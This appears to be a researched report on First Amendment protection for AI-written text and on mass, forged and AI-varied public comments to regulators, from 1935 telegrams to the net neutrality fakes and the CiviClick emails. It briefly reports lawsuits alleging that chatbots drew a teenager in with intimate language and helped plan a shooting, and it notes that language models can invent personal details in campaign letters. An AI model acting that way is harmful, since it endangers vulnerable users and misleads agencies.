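Conway relied mainly on a question that Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned two state laws limiting how social media platforms remove and rank posts. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts, but the majority said that a platform engages in expression when it decides what to include in its feed. Barrett agreed but raised a doubt about automated decisions.

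Suppose a platform's staff decide to exclude posts that support some position and write an algorithm to find and delete them. The algorithm carries out a choice that people made. Now suppose the owners instead tell an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful", and a language model decides what the word covers. Barrett asked whether "a human being with First Amendment rights" has then made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the second example.

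Barrett wrote only for herself, and she said the law "might" be different in such a case. She was also discussing software that removes other people's posts, while Character.AI's chatbots compose their own sentences. FIRE also disputes her reasoning, arguing that developers never really give up control because they choose the training material and teach the model what counts as hateful. This argument works for a company that trains its own model, but it is less convincing for a platform that buys a finished tool and doesn't know how its makers defined "hateful."

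In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) names a federal appeals court and a North Carolina trial court that relied on Barrett's opinion in 2025, and complains that judges are using an open question to jump to conclusions. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose denied motions by several large technology companies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) summarises the ruling as protecting blocking speech but not recommending it. These decisions are about software that sorts and promotes material, so they offer little guidance on sentences that a model composes.

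Cases about text that a machine composed are still pending. California's courts have grouped roughly a dozen wrongful-death and product liability suits against OpenAI. In a federal suit over a shooting at Florida State University, a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack is contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

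### The case for protection

Corbin Barthold wrote *AI + 1A* for TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, and has since joined NetChoice, the industry group that brought the *Moody* case. He starts with the reader's rights, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Federal law let the Post Office hold back "communist political propaganda", including Corliss Lamont's copy of the *Peking Review*, until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court struck the law down because it burdened Lamont's right to read what he liked. Justice William Brennan wrote in a separate opinion that the Court did not need to decide whether a foreign government had any right to send the magazine.

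*Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976) extended the idea to advertising. Virginia had banned pharmacists from advertising prescription drug prices. The Court struck down the ban, giving weight to customers' interest in knowing the prices, which it said might be stronger than their interest in the day's most urgent political debate.

If Americans have a right to receive a hostile government's propaganda and a pharmacy's price list, then a chatbot's lack of rights is no reason to keep its answers from them. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson made much the same argument for protection in 2023, according to Dobson Santiago. The government also cannot get around readers' rights by pressuring suppliers. In *Smith v. California* (1959), which concerned a bookseller convicted of possessing an obscene book, the Supreme Court reasoned that if the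 law held him responsible for the contents of every book in his shop, he would stock fewer, and his customers would lose lawful books along with unlawful ones. Barthold argues that AI companies held responsible for all their products' output would likewise make those products refuse more than the law required.

The company's own claim rests on editing. Developers choose the text a model learns from, hire people to rate its draft answers, and write rules about what it should refuse. *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), by the Center for Democracy & Technology and EFF, compares these decisions to a cable company's choice of channels. Another precedent is *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court let the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade in Boston exclude a gay, lesbian and bisexual group. The organisers had admitted nearly everyone else and had not required a common theme, but they were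 still speaking through the parade as a whole.

Barthold's AI example is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google for the opinions they saw in the pictures, and Google changed the product. The episode is good evidence that a model's general tendencies can express a company's choices, but weaker evidence that any single answer does, since perhaps nobody at the company has seen that answer.

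Free speech law requires much less control than copyright law does. Jason Allen may have no copyright in his Midjourney picture because he did not determine its details, but free speech law protected the parade organisers in Boston even though they didn't determine what each group would sing or carry. Barthold also mentions Jackson Pollock, who could not have known where every splash of paint would fall. So a person can have a free speech right to publish a text without having copyright in it.

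The user's claim is the simplest of the three. If someone asks a chatbot for a polite email telling a neighbour to turn down the music, CDT and EFF say "the output is primarily the expression of the user", with the program as a writing tool. FIRE adds that courts protect the making of speech as well as the finished product, because otherwise a state could stop people from writing books instead of banning them. It asks whether, without that protection, the government could forbid AI systems to produce text that criticises officials. Such a law would block the resident's letter before it was written.

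### The case against

Critics who accept much of this can still point out that neither the company nor Sewell Setzer chose the sentence that appeared on his screen. The law professor Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are nobody's expression. Garcia's lawyers argued similarly, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. They cited *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), in which the Supreme Court protected a man who had burned an American flag, and argued that a speaker has to intend a message. Language models "have no intentions in the sense that humans do".

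The company replied that courts ask about intention only when someone claims that an act, such as burning a flag, was a way of saying something. Conway agreed that the test is meant for such acts, but she still thought that words must be expressive to count as speech, which led her to Barrett's question.

Conway also noted that a chatbot is not a person, citing an old case in which a federal appeals court declined to hear a free speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat. The company called this a humorous footnote that had nothing to do with listeners. The objection has merit, because a ruling that Blackie had no rights does not decide whether people who wanted to hear him had any. Dobson Santiago would ask only whether the text carried meaning for the reader, which is easier to answer than whether the machine meant anything.

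But the listener cases do not quite reach this far. People wrote the *Peking Review* and set the drug prices in Virginia. Barthold admits this about *Lamont*, and he acknowledges that the Supreme Court has sometimes described the right to hear as completing someone else's right to speak. The cases establish that speech can be protected even if its sender has no constitutional rights, but none involved a text that no human had composed. A court that extends them to chatbots will therefore be going a step further, even if a short one.

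John Ehrett and Brad Littlejohn raise a more basic objection in a *National Affairs* essay that Barthold discusses at length. They hold that the founders understood free speech as a natural right of human beings, and they want the Supreme Court to reconsider whether business corporations have it at all. Barthold answers that Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal* would then lose their protection along with the AI companies. That is a lot of protection to give up for a rule about chatbots. Their argument also doesn't affect the resident's own claim, because she is a human being with something to say.

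The remaining worry is that if customers have a right to receive whatever a chatbot produces, the company selling it could challenge almost any safety rule as a limit on their reading. Dobson Santiago favours listener rights but concedes that without some limit on those rights, Garcia and every plaintiff after her would lose. Genevieve Lakier, a legal scholar cited in the same article, calls this a "Lochner problem", after *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court used the Constitution to strike down a limit on bakers' working hours. More recently, in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court treated the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions as speech and struck down a state privacy law.

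One answer is to separate what a machine communicates from what it does. Tim Wu, another law professor, has argued that functional machine output should not count as speech merely because it conveys information. Dobson Santiago draws a comparable line for chatbots, protecting ideas and information but not operational design. The Florida district court did something similar in *Garcia*. A state can require an app to check its users' ages or give them a way to report problems without regulating what any chatbot says.

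The line is hard to apply when the alleged defect is in the conversation itself. Conway listed the characters' human mannerisms among the design choices that Garcia could challenge, and some of those mannerisms were words, such as "Uhm". Dobson Santiago says that a lawnmower without a blade guard is dangerous whatever it communicates. But if a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate language, the defect is what the chatbot tells him.

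Barthold thinks this is a reason to give up the product argument for anything a chatbot says. Books are products too, and the state cannot recall one because its ideas upset people. He would let governments regulate an AI company's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use. A rule about content would usually face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. He thinks a rule against chatbots urging a child to commit suicide might pass that test, but he doubts that a rule against chatbots agreeing too much with a child's opinions could.

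Companies could still lose cases even if the law protects chatbot output. CDT and EFF say that after calling the output speech, courts would still have to decide how strictly to review a rule and whether a company can be liable for harm. On a panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center also rejected both extremes, but accepted that some of what developers do is expressive. Her position fits the two decisions better than either extreme does. The court in Cason applied a constitutional standard for publishers and then looked for fault and damage, and the court in Conway tried to separate the app's design from its ideas.

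### The resident's letter

Most of this dispute does not affect the resident, because she can claim her own right to speak when she sends her letter to the government. The company in *Garcia* relied instead on its user's right to read a chatbot's words. Nobody in that case had adopted a chatbot's words as their own and sent them to someone else, so Conway did not have to decide whether a person who does this is speaking. The order does not bind other courts, and it depends partly on what the company failed to explain at an early stage of the case.

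Even the answer to Barrett's question favours the resident. In Barrett's example, the AI tool removes posts that no human has looked at. The resident, by contrast, read her letter, found that it said what she meant and decided to send it, which is an expressive choice on any ordinary understanding. The program had produced its text before she made that choice, and she could have rejected all of it.

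*Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), which FIRE cites, is a closer precedent than *Garcia* because it dealt with people publishing material that AI had helped to make, as the resident does. California had passed a law against distributing "materially deceptive" AI-made depictions of election candidates, and a federal judge blocked it because it probably violated the First Amendment. The judge held that the risks of AI did not justify stifling political debate. However, this was an early ruling by a single trial court.

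A general ban on using AI to write to officials would therefore probably fail. The resident could also invoke the right to petition the government, which the same amendment protects and which has its own history with form letters. An agency has more freedom over its own docket, where it already sets deadlines and formats. Whether it could make her disclose the program's help is a separate question. But it could not justify rejecting her letter by quoting Conway's doubts about words strung together by an LLM. The resident connected these words to her life by reading and sending them, so the agency would be refusing to hear from a person.

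Her position weakens as she does less. If she sends the letter unread, she can still claim the three points she typed and the decision to object, but Barrett's question is a serious one for the sentences she never saw. Under the standing instruction, she chose neither the proposal nor the argument. Barthold accepts that AI agents might one day act so far from human input that no person's editorial right is involved. He would then rely on the audience's rights, and he claims a right to read what agents write to each other on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. For an agent's comment on wood stoves, that right could stop the government from hiding the text from people who want to read it, but it would not require the agency to treat the text as the resident's view.

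## How were form letters and paid letter campaigns treated before AI?

In June 1935, Congress was considering a bill to break up the holding companies that controlled much of the American electricity industry. Its "death sentence" clause would have let the Securities and Exchange Commission abolish companies that could not show they belonged to an integrated system. By the end of the month, opponents had sent Congress more than 800,000 letters and telegrams (Beito, 2018, *New Deal Mass Surveillance*), and the House soon rejected the clause.

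Denis Driscoll, a congressman from Pennsylvania, noticed that a suspicious number of the telegrams came from the small town of Warren, many from people whose surnames began with B. On July 16, the manager of a telegraph company in Warren told a Senate committee that a utility company's representative had written the messages, put names from the city directory on 1,300 of them and paid to send them, according to Papers Past's *Bogus Telegrams*, a newspaper report of the testimony. The representative had apparently not asked any of the people he named. Time magazine identified his employer as Associated Gas & Electric and reported that he had admitted sending hundreds of unauthorised telegrams.

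The utility executive Wendell Willkie called the fakes "an infinitesimal percentage" of the protests. He had a point, since 1,300 telegrams would be less than 0.2 percent of the total. Investigators also found fakes from other towns, however. The forgeries put every later witness for the industry on the defensive, and Congress passed the bill that August with a weaker version of the clause.

Senator Hugo Black of Alabama, who chaired the committee, used the scandal to justify a much wider search. As Beito describes, Black had the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) make telegraph companies open their files. Staff from the committee and the FCC read 35,000 to 50,000 telegrams a day for nearly three months, copying anything related to lobbying, which they took to include almost any political reference. They probably examined about five million, including those of every member of Congress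 and private messages from many people who had signed their own names. Court rulings in 1936 limited the committee's powers.

### Three answers from the Supreme Court

Black also introduced a bill in response to the telegrams, according to the U.S. Senate's history of his career. Congress did not pass a general law on lobbying until 1946, when it required people paid to influence legislation to register and report their spending. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), prosecutors accused a cotton broker and others of failing to report spending, including the cost of a letter campaign to Congress.

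The Supreme Court read the law narrowly and upheld it by five votes to three. It held that Congress could require disclosure of direct pressure on its members, including pressure through "an artificially stimulated letter campaign". Chief Justice Earl Warren reasoned that legislators could not judge the pressure on them without knowing who was paying for it. The law did not forbid such campaigns, but it required those who raised or spent the money to report it. A farmer who only wrote a letter at their urging did not have to report anything. Black, by then a Supreme Court justice, joined a dissent on the grounds that the law was too vague.

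Seven years later, he wrote the Court's opinion in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). Railroads had hired a public relations firm to turn Pennsylvania's public and officials against the trucking industry. The firm prepared material that appeared to come from independent citizens and civic groups. This was an early example of astroturfing, or making a paid or centrally run campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. The truckers sued under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law.

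The Court ruled unanimously for the railroads. Black called the deception reprehensible but held that it made no difference under the Sherman Act, which regulates business competition, not political activity. He would not assume that Congress had meant to restrict the right to petition the government. The ruling covered only that statute, so it left legislatures free to deal with hidden sponsors in other ways and did not permit anyone to sign a stranger's name.

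Neither case decided what officials must do with the letters they receive. *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) came closest to settling that question. A Minnesota law required public colleges to discuss policy with a representative chosen by the faculty union, and instructors outside the union objected that this shut them out. The Court held that the rights to speak and petition do not oblige policymakers "to listen or respond". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore has to consider the resident's letter about her wood stove only because Congress required it in the Administrative Procedure Act.

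Under these decisions, an organiser may recruit any number of letter-writers, and officials mostly decide how much weight to give the letters. Congress may require disclosure of who paid for the letters, although the Court has been warier of making individual pamphleteers identify themselves. Congress has not required this disclosure for comments on regulations. The lobbying law that replaced the 1946 act exempts written comments filed in a public proceeding.

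### What an agency does with ten thousand copies

In the 1990s, identical comments arriving by fax could tie up a government office's machines for days. Garbow and McDermott, then senior lawyers at the EPA, wrote in *Comments on Rulemaking vs. Democracy* (2014) that software had since made it easy for staff to group and count identical comments. Revesz described an agency that used a de-duplication tool, which finds repeated text, to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones.

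An agency may then post one copy as a sample. The Administrative Conference of the United States is a federal body that recommends improvements in agency procedure. Its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) advises agencies that post a sample to explain how people can check that their own comments arrived, and to count every copy in the total they report.

Suppose a stove manufacturers' association writes a letter saying that the two-year deadline is too short, and the resident and 9,999 other people sign it. The EPA has to consider the argument about the deadline, but it can answer all ten thousand people at once. If the resident adds a sentence about power cuts, the software should flag it as new so that someone at the agency reads it. All of this depends on the copies looking alike, and an organiser can now use an AI program to word each one differently.

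Courts reinforce this practice. Holm and Goodwin (2025) point out in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* that judges generally fault an agency only for failing to answer arguments about technical matters, law or competing interests. Individuals mostly send mass comments with little new information, so agencies have less reason to study them closely. Holm and Goodwin consider this unfair to people whose best evidence is a story about where they live.

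Lawyers disagree about whether the number of copies should matter. Richard Pierce, an administrative law scholar, wrote in a statement attached to the Conference's recommendations that bare statements of support or opposition have "no value" in an agency's decision. His main reason, that commenters select themselves and so can't represent the public, is a good one.

Garbow and McDermott agree that agencies shouldn't decide rules by majority vote, but they still find the number of letters informative. Someone who signs an environmental group's letter is telling the agency that she trusts the group's analysis. Additional signatures don't make the analysis more accurate, but they do show how widely people value it. A large response can also show an agency that it has misjudged who cares about a proposal.

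The legal scholar Nina Mendelson gives an example of this in her own statement to the Conference. In the early 2000s, the Coast Guard planned zones on the Great Lakes where it could practise with live ammunition. It considered the plan justified and low-risk, but later abandoned it. Mendelson argues that if the Coast Guard had seriously sought comments, it would have discovered how strongly the public objected. Whether the public's views matter also depends on the statute. Public affection for an animal does not help an agency decide whether the species is endangered, but an agency that manages public land has to weigh scenery and recreation against mining. On the wood stove rule, the EPA could learn from ten thousand signatures that many people fear the deadline, but not whether manufacturers can meet it.

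### Do the campaigns change anything?

Most comments to federal agencies come from organised campaigns. *Public Pressure*, a chapter of Judge-Lord's study of such campaigns, compares these comments to petition signatures. The evidence that they change rules directly is fairly weak.

Steve Balla and colleagues examined about 1,000 campaigns on 21 EPA rules proposed between 2012 and 2016. The average letter had 223 words, according to a summary by the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Half the campaigns drew 408 submissions or fewer, but a few very large ones raised the average to 10,487. The researchers compared the campaigns with comments that companies and organisations submitted in their own names.

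| | Mass comment campaigns | Comments from companies and organisations |
|---|---|---|
| EPA acknowledged the comment in its published response | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of references to the comment | 3 | 14 |
| Requested changes consistent with the final rule | 26% | 42% |

The last row does not show that form letters are less persuasive. Campaigns mostly wanted stricter rules, while regulated companies often asked for lighter requirements or more time, which may be easier for an agency to grant. *Policy Influence*, another chapter by Judge-Lord, also questions the comparison. The Sierra Club's lawyers write its technical comments and its digital team writes its form letters, but both want the same result. If the letters help the lawyers' comment succeed, the success would be recorded in the table as the lawyers'.

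Judge-Lord therefore compared whole coalitions of organisations that wanted the same outcome. His research assistants scored how far each final rule moved towards what a coalition had asked for. He found little evidence that a public campaign directly improved the result. Campaigns did make members of Congress more likely to get involved, and coalitions with more legislators on their side did better. But legislators tended to side with business coalitions, while public interest coalitions ran 35 of the 46 campaigns in his sample. One business campaign, by payday lenders, produced more than a million comments and won a somewhat weaker rule.

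Any effect of these campaigns is hard to measure because groups choose when to run them. If groups save campaigns for the fights they expect to lose, the campaigns will look useless even when they help. Judge-Lord does find some evidence that numbers help when the concern is distributive justice, and *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* reports this pattern for environmental justice, based on 42 million comments to 40 agencies.

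*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) used language models to match 70,075 comments with the individual requirements they discussed in 36 EPA rulemakings. The EPA revised 62.3 percent of the requirements that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3 percent of those that at least one supported, a difference that could easily be chance. If the agency were counting votes, it should have revised the opposed requirements more often than the supported ones. Most of the revisions were to requirements that no commenter had mentioned. The study probably underrepresents form letters, because many contained too little usable text to analyse.

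An organiser who wants to change a rule should therefore probably pay for one good technical comment before paying for a million signatures. But companies have bought the signatures, partly because a large number can be useful in public even if the agency's lawyers ignore it.

### Twenty-two million comments on net neutrality

Net neutrality rules prevent internet providers from blocking websites, slowing them, or charging for faster delivery. The FCC adopted such rules in 2015 and repealed them in 2017. The repeal proposal drew more than 22 million comments. In May 2021, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

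The broadband industry paid for about 8.5 million fake comments to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) supporting the repeal of net neutrality rules. It did so through Broadband for America, a group whose members included AT&T and Comcast. According to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, the group spent $4.2 million generating the comments, although Pierce put the industry's spending at $8.2 million. According to internal documents, the aim was to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress.

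Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that the group hired six lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketing. These companies were supposed to advertise the campaign and offer gift cards or sweepstakes entries to people who joined, but nearly all of them made up the responses. Those companies copied names and addresses they had already collected and told their clients that these people had agreed to take part. One company used personal details stolen in a data breach and posted online. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) lists US Senators Jeff Merkley and Pat Toomey among the people whose names appeared on comments.

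Supporters of net neutrality produced slightly more fake comments than the industry did. A 19-year-old college student in California used automated software to file 7.7 million comments under false names. Investigators could not trace another 1.6 million, many of which gave addresses outside the United States.

New York reached settlements with three of the companies in 2021 and three more in 2023. The table uses figures from Insurance Journal (2023).

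| Company | Fake comments to the FCC | What it paid |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | About 4.8 million | Part of a joint total above $4.4 million |
| React2Media | About 329,000 | Part of the same total |
| Opt-Intelligence | More than 250,000 | Part of the same total |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000, of which $100,000 went to San Diego's district attorney |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 |
| Ifficient | More than 840,000, supplied by companies it had hired | $85,000, shared between New York and Colorado |

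Lead ID's penalty came to two cents for each fake comment sent to the FCC. The six companies paid about $5 million in total, not much more than Arbel says the industry group spent on the comments. The 2021 settlements also required the companies to change how they ran later campaigns. Lead generators from the broadband campaign had also produced more than a million fake comments in other rulemakings. LCX alone had invented responses that were used in about 900,000 comments to the EPA and an Interior Department bureau.

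The companies that had supplied false consent paid penalties, but Broadband for America and its members did not. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded that they had not broken New York law. She called it troubling that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role, but, as in *Noerr*, hiding the sponsor had no legal consequence.

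The industry's suppliers needed only a database of names and some standard text, while the student used a program that could fill in a form repeatedly. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law review article based on a report to the Administrative Conference, notes that only about 6 percent of the comments were unique. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments entered the docket in the same second. The article counts 9.3 million comments under false identities. This figure equals the total of the student's comments and the untraced ones, so it appears to exclude the industry's 8.5 million, which carried real people's names.

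Randolph May, who had commented in every net neutrality proceeding for fifteen years, told the Conference that the flood of comments often overwhelmed the FCC's filing system and made it nearly impossible to search for useful ones. The law review article still concludes that such comments were not a crisis and that nobody had shown widespread harm to the content of rules. This seems right for 2017, when most of the comments were plainly copies and the FCC did not have to treat them as 22 million separate arguments.

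### Mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed

In June 2021, six weeks after the attorney general's report, the Administrative Conference adopted a nonbinding recommendation to agencies on these problems. It distinguished three kinds of comment that were mixed together in the net neutrality docket.

Mass comments are comments the public submits in large volumes, including identical letters from an organised campaign. The Administrative Conference of the United States treats them as a matter of how agencies sort and display them. It recommends a shared de-duplication tool for all agencies and suggests that agencies invite organisers to file one letter with many signatures. It states that widespread participation is not a problem in itself. Campaign groups had pressed for this view in a joint statement published by Free Press, which advocates for net neutrality. They objected to treating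 comments from the public like fraudulent ones, and they worried that even the improved draft might dismiss mass comments as disruptive.

The Conference defined computer-generated comments as those whose "substantive content" comes from software rather than from people. It recommended that agencies flag these comments where they can, or store them separately, and consider testing whether a human is submitting the form. It also said that an agency that knowingly relies on such a comment should disclose this when it issues the final rule. The Conference did not tell agencies to reject these comments, but it warned that they might mislead an agency and noted that the Administrative Procedure Act invites comments from "interested persons".

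This definition is narrower than the one Revesz used three years later, which included comments only partly generated by a computer. The resident who typed three points about her stove could reasonably say that the substance of her letter was her own, even though a program wrote the sentences. The Conference wrote before ChatGPT existed and did not discuss such a case, but it did foresee that agencies would have trouble telling computer-generated comments from human ones.

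The Conference advises agencies to let people report comments falsely attributed to them, even after the deadline, and ask for the removal of the comment or their name. An agency may still rely on something in such a comment, but it should then keep an anonymous version in the docket and disclose in the final rule that the comment was falsely attributed.

The recommendation deliberately avoided saying whether the number of comments should influence a decision. Pierce and May wanted the Conference to go further and consider discouraging mass comments. Pierce blamed all three problems on the public's mistaken belief that rulemaking is a vote. That belief helps explain why anyone would pay for 8.5 million comments. But Mendelson replied, persuasively, that agencies can deal with forgery directly, without discouraging real people from writing.

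### Borrowed words and borrowed names

Mendelson also notes that large companies usually hire lawyers to write their comments, and people still attribute the views to the companies. She would treat individuals who use a group's wording the same way. Agencies largely do so already. They may give a form letter little weight, but they do not question whether it is the signer's own statement. If the utility representative in Warren had written the same telegram and taken it door to door for signatures, Black might still have investigated who was paying, but the signatures would have been genuine.

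This precedent favours the resident, whose AI-drafted letter carries her own name. But the older practice required little agreement from the people named. If the lead generators had actually given out the gift cards, millions of people might have clicked a button to allow the use of their names without reading the comment or caring about net neutrality. The attorney general would then probably have had no fraud case against the companies. An organiser using AI could get the same sort of consent for letters that the people named never see.

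An agency also cannot always evaluate a comment apart from the name on it. If someone forges a letter from a professor that contains a sound calculation, the EPA can remove the professor's name and check the calculation. But if a letter forged in the resident's name says that her stove is her only heat when the power fails, removing her name leaves a claim about a house that nobody can identify, from a person who may never have been there.

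## What changes when AI makes every letter in a campaign different?

Software that looks for repeated text can reduce 20,000 copies of a form letter to a single entry. If the organiser uses AI to word each letter differently, the same software will find 20,000 separate comments. At three minutes each, reading them would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one employee.

The agency's duty to respond grows much less, because the agency can still answer a shared argument once. The extra work is finding which letters share an argument. Software that compares meaning instead of wording could do much of this sorting, since Spangher and colleagues have already used language models to match comments with rules on a large scale. But the resident's letter might then be grouped with thousands of others about cost and reliability, and agency staff might never read her sentence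 about having no other heat when the power fails.

Varied letters can also put false evidence into the record. Suppose the organiser asks the program to give every household its own reasons for opposing the deadline on wood stoves. One letter mentions an oxygen machine, another a road that snow closes for weeks, another a grandmother who can't afford electric heating. The letters look like 20,000 reports from people's homes, but the program may have made up the details. Invented details would mislead the agency even if everyone named on the letters opposed the rule.

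### Twenty thousand emails to an air district

The best-documented suspected case is in Southern California, where the South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution in Orange County and large parts of Los Angeles, Riverside and San Bernardino counties. Its staff spent nearly two years preparing two rules to shift homes from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules would have set sales targets for electric models and charged manufacturers, distributors and installers a fee on gas ones, starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. Residents could still have bought gas appliances. The district estimated that the rules would have averted nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma. Its board rejected them 7 to 5 on June 6, 2025.

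Before the vote, opponents of the rules sent more than 20,000 emails to a district that usually gets a handful of comments on an agenda item. In a report in Government Technology, the Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign.

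Klink told the newspaper that the district's staff had poorly explained what the rules would cost, and that CiviClick had made it easy for residents to tell board members their concerns. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections* that the company had approached more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If each email came from a different person, about 4 percent of the people approached responded, which is possible for a campaign that used several channels.

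The district reviewed the emails' language patterns and metadata, found them suspect and contacted roughly 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Only five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it.

Unless the three people who denied writing had forgotten, some of the emails were sent without the consent of the people named on them. Five replies are too few to estimate how many. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of senders who would deny writing could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. They weren't a random sample, because 170 other people did not answer. People who had never written to the district might have been less likely to reply, if they took its message for spam, or more likely, if they were annoyed. The district said it had too few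 responses to draw a definitive conclusion.

Nobody has established what AI did in the campaign. CiviClick's website offered "artificial intelligence message assistance" for writing custom letters, so the company had the means to vary them. But it did not answer the newspaper's questions, and the district never concluded that a language model had written the emails. If residents read a draft from CiviClick and pressed send, their emails were AI-assisted comments. If the company wrote the emails and filled in names from its database, they were an AI-produced campaign sent in other people's names. The replies are consistent with a mixture of the two.

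The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform had made "the ultimate difference", according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*, but he had every reason to exaggerate. The piece is a press release from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules. Board members also had other reasons to hesitate. A federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023, and in the weeks before the vote a US attorney threatened to challenge in court any ban or penalty on gas appliances. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the board's meeting, and many of the opponents among them worried about the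 cost. If two members had changed sides, the result would have reversed, so the emails or any of these other pressures may have been decisive.

Klink did not tell the newspaper who had paid for the campaign. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of Southern California Gas, a public opponent of the rules. That connection is a reason to investigate who paid, but it does not show that the utility paid for any of it. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Prosecutors had not opened a formal investigation when Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* appeared that month.

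The officials' letter also covered a campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the regional air district was reviewing its own rules on gas appliances. Opponents there used Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. A San Pablo resident told the San Francisco Chronicle that a letter in their name "was forged", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). In October, Green reported in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (2026) that Chevron had given $150,000 to a group accused of using AI to oppose the rules. The group claimed victory after regulators recommended a delay.

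In North Carolina in 2025, CiviClick emails supported expanding a gas pipeline, and local officials said constituents had denied sending messages in their names. County commissioners suspected a campaign because the emails resembled one another. If AI varied the wording, it did not vary it enough to hide the common source. As in California, the denials are evidence about whether people consented, and someone could have forged every one of these letters without AI.

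### A surge with no organiser

An agency can face the same amount of reading without a campaign if enough people separately ask a chatbot for help. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for such surges in 12 countries. They used language models to search for candidates and draft a record of each, and reviewed the results by hand. They required each case to have a plausible way for AI to make submissions easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a public statement by an official or a reputable outside source blaming AI for the change. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 qualified, from 11 jurisdictions.

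The researchers use "agentic" in the paper's title broadly, counting ordinary chatbots with tools such as web search as agents. In 87 percent of the cases, language models made legally sophisticated text easy to produce, and people handled the rest of the process themselves. The researchers saw no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. Most people appeared to be acting in good faith, although a few cases were organised attacks, such as mass challenges to voters' registrations in the United States.

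Submissions became longer or more complex in 90 percent of the cases, more numerous in 60 percent, and both in half. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025, and some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Limiting how many times a person can file would not prevent letters of that length.

The study can't show that AI caused any of these surges. It relies on what officials and journalists said about them, only 25 of the cases include figures over time, and in some of those the rise began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Its method could also miss surges that nobody publicly blamed on AI. American rulemaking gives another reason to be cautious about the cause, because the published comments that Marcum and Paine measured had already grown about sixfold by 2008–2015, long before a chatbot could write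 a usable letter.

Some services fall between an organised campaign and a surge of people writing separately. Hannah and Paul George, of Kent, England, estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours opposing plans to convert a building near their home into a mosque. They then designed Objector, an AI service that scans a planning application, ranks the possible grounds for objecting and writes letters, speeches and videos. Each customer decides to object, and nobody needs to recruit them. But if fifty neighbours use the service against the same building, the council may receive fifty versions of the same legal points.

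### Should sincere people in bulk count as a campaign?

An agency can mostly read and answer these letters as a group, just as it does with form letters. If 20,000 people each have a chatbot write to the EPA about the stove deadline, the agency can give them all one answer. No one loses anything by sharing an answer, provided that someone has checked the letters for new facts.

In an organised campaign, however, the number of letters partly measures the size of the mailing list, because an organiser chooses the moment, asks people to write and supplies the message. If 20,000 people instead noticed the proposal and decided separately to object, the EPA learns more about how widely people worry. If it treated them as one campaign, it would lose that information and tell each writer that they had merely joined a campaign they had never heard of.

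Wording no longer distinguishes very well between an organised campaign and unrelated residents who each used AI. People who ask the same model about the same proposal tend to get the same reasons, because models fill gaps with general points. An organiser can ask that same model for 20,000 letters, each in a different style. Similar wording used to be fairly good evidence of a common source, but a rule that relied on it now could label unrelated residents a campaign and miss an actual campaign.

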